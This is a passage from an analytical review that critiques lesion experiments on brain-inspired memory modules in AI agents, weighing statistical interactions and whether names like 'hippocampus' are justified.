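Only one of the five single lesions, removing the hippocampus, changed the score by a statistically significant amount. Removing the temporal lobe or the prefrontal cortex raised the score, though by amounts that could be due to chance. Li and colleagues attribute these gains to "tight coupling", meaning that each module depends so much on the others that removing one disrupts the system in ways that don't reflect its true contribution. If so, the drop in score after removing the hippocampus doesn't measure its true contribution either.

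Li and colleagues also suggest that the prefrontal cortex and temporal lobe modules lower scores on easy questions but raise them on questions that combine several facts. Removing the prefrontal cortex module lowered the score on those harder questions from 73.0% to 56.8%, a difference of six answers out of 37. But the full system also scored 56.8% on a set of 37 questions after Li and colleagues changed how it recognises questions about time, so a change of this size can evidently occur without removing a module.

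The pairs are more puzzling. Removing the hippocampus lowers the score by 24.6 points, but removing the amygdala as well brings back 20.6 of them. Removing the temporal lobe instead brings back 21.6. For the hippocampus and the amygdala, the interaction is

77.4 − 52.8 − 75.4 + 73.4 = 22.6 points

with a standard error of about 6.4 if the four scores are independent. As in the Sprague effect, the second lesion partly undoes the first.

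Li and colleagues interpret the pairs as evidence that modules improve performance more together than the sum of their separate effects. But adding either the prefrontal cortex or the temporal lobe module to a system with neither raises the score by about 3 points, while adding both lowers it by 1.5, so the interaction is −7.5 points. Its standard error is nearly 6 points, so there may be no interaction.

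Their interpretation also doesn't explain why a system without its hippocampus improves when it loses another module. The remaining modules may supply misleading memories when the hippocampus is missing. The software might instead switch to a different search method when two modules are absent, or the tests that removed one module might have used a different version of the software from those that removed two. The retrieval logs would probably show which explanation is right.

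BMAM's five modules allow 32 combinations, of which the table covers ten. An experimenter could test all 32 without retraining and calculate Shapley values, as in CapaBench. At the reported cost of about $0.001 per question, running each combination three times on the 199 questions would cost about $20, plus the cost of building the memories.

### A compound lesion without a culprit

Sometimes an experimenter can't remove one mechanism without removing others. In *Where Reliability Lives*, Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026) faced this problem with a simulated mining settlement where five agents draw water, dig ore and haul it. A separate program checks every attempted action against the state of the world and keeps the only official record. The agents in these lesion experiments were ordinary deterministic programs, but they had the kinds of memory component that designers add to language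 models. Marsden and colleagues compared the full agents with six lesioned versions, running each of the seven conditions three times, for one simulated week per run.

The most harmful lesion removed the gate that controls which observations become lasting beliefs. On average, stored beliefs rose from 817 to 44,021 and successful actions fell from 16.7 to 5.7. The worst run with the gate had 16 successful actions and the best run without it had seven, so the deficit is clear even with three runs each.

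The gate screens observations for novelty, limits how many the agent takes in, and passes the accepted ones to the memory. The lesion removed all three functions together, so Marsden and colleagues rightly decline to attribute the collapse to any one of them. The agents could have failed because they stored too much, because they stored the wrong things, or because the software had trouble handling so many records. Restoring only the limit, with observations admitted at random, would show whether the number of beliefs alone was enough to cause the collapse.

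They are similarly careful about lesions that did no harm. Removing "sleep", the period when the agents reorganise their memories, made no difference in a quiet week, but a week may be too short to show a benefit. In another experiment, sleep was harmful. The agents formed speculative beliefs while asleep, and in each run they acted on a false one, attempting the same impossible delivery more than 800 times. Agents without sleep never formed the belief.

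Marsden and colleagues later replaced the programs with a language model that had no lasting memory of its own. When they shut it down partway through its duties and restarted it, it resumed work in all three runs without repeating completed work. The official record contained everything it needed. A language-model agent may therefore show no deficit after losing its private memory if its surroundings preserve the information.

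### Are the brain-region names earned?

Names such as "episodic memory" and "semantic memory" are easy to justify when they describe what a store contains. Anyone can open MFM's files and see that some record particular events while others state general facts. RecMem's name for its word-for-word store, "subconscious memory", is less apt. The store is a searchable list of messages, and removing it harms the system's answers more than removing either of the other two stores.

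Calling a module a hippocampus makes the stronger claim that it plays a similar role to the brain region. BMAM's deficit is weak evidence for this, because a system that answers questions about past conversations will probably do badly without its main record of them, whatever that record is called. RecMem's score fell 29 points when Dai and colleagues removed its list of messages, slightly more than BMAM's fell without its hippocampus.

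A brain-region name is useful if it leads to a prediction that a plainer name wouldn't. People with damage to the hippocampus often lose recent memories but keep older ones, and a common explanation is that the cortex gradually takes over their storage. BMAM imitates this by copying important, frequently used episodes into its temporal-lobe module. If this works, a system without its hippocampus module should still remember what it has copied, and removing the temporal lobe as well should make it worse. But in Li and colleagues' experiment, removing the temporal lobe raised the score from 52.8% to 74.4%.

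This doesn't prove that the copying fails, because a change in how the software searches could also explain the improvement. But the analogy predicts the opposite, and removing any of the other four modules produced no significant deficit that might support their names. "Episode store", "fact store" and "question router" would describe BMAM's modules just as well. Justifying the name "hippocampus" would take a more specific test. The experimenter could remove that module after the system has copied some episodes, then ask about copied and uncopied episodes of the same age. If the name fits, the system should remember the copied episodes much better, and lose that advantage when the temporal lobe module is removed too.
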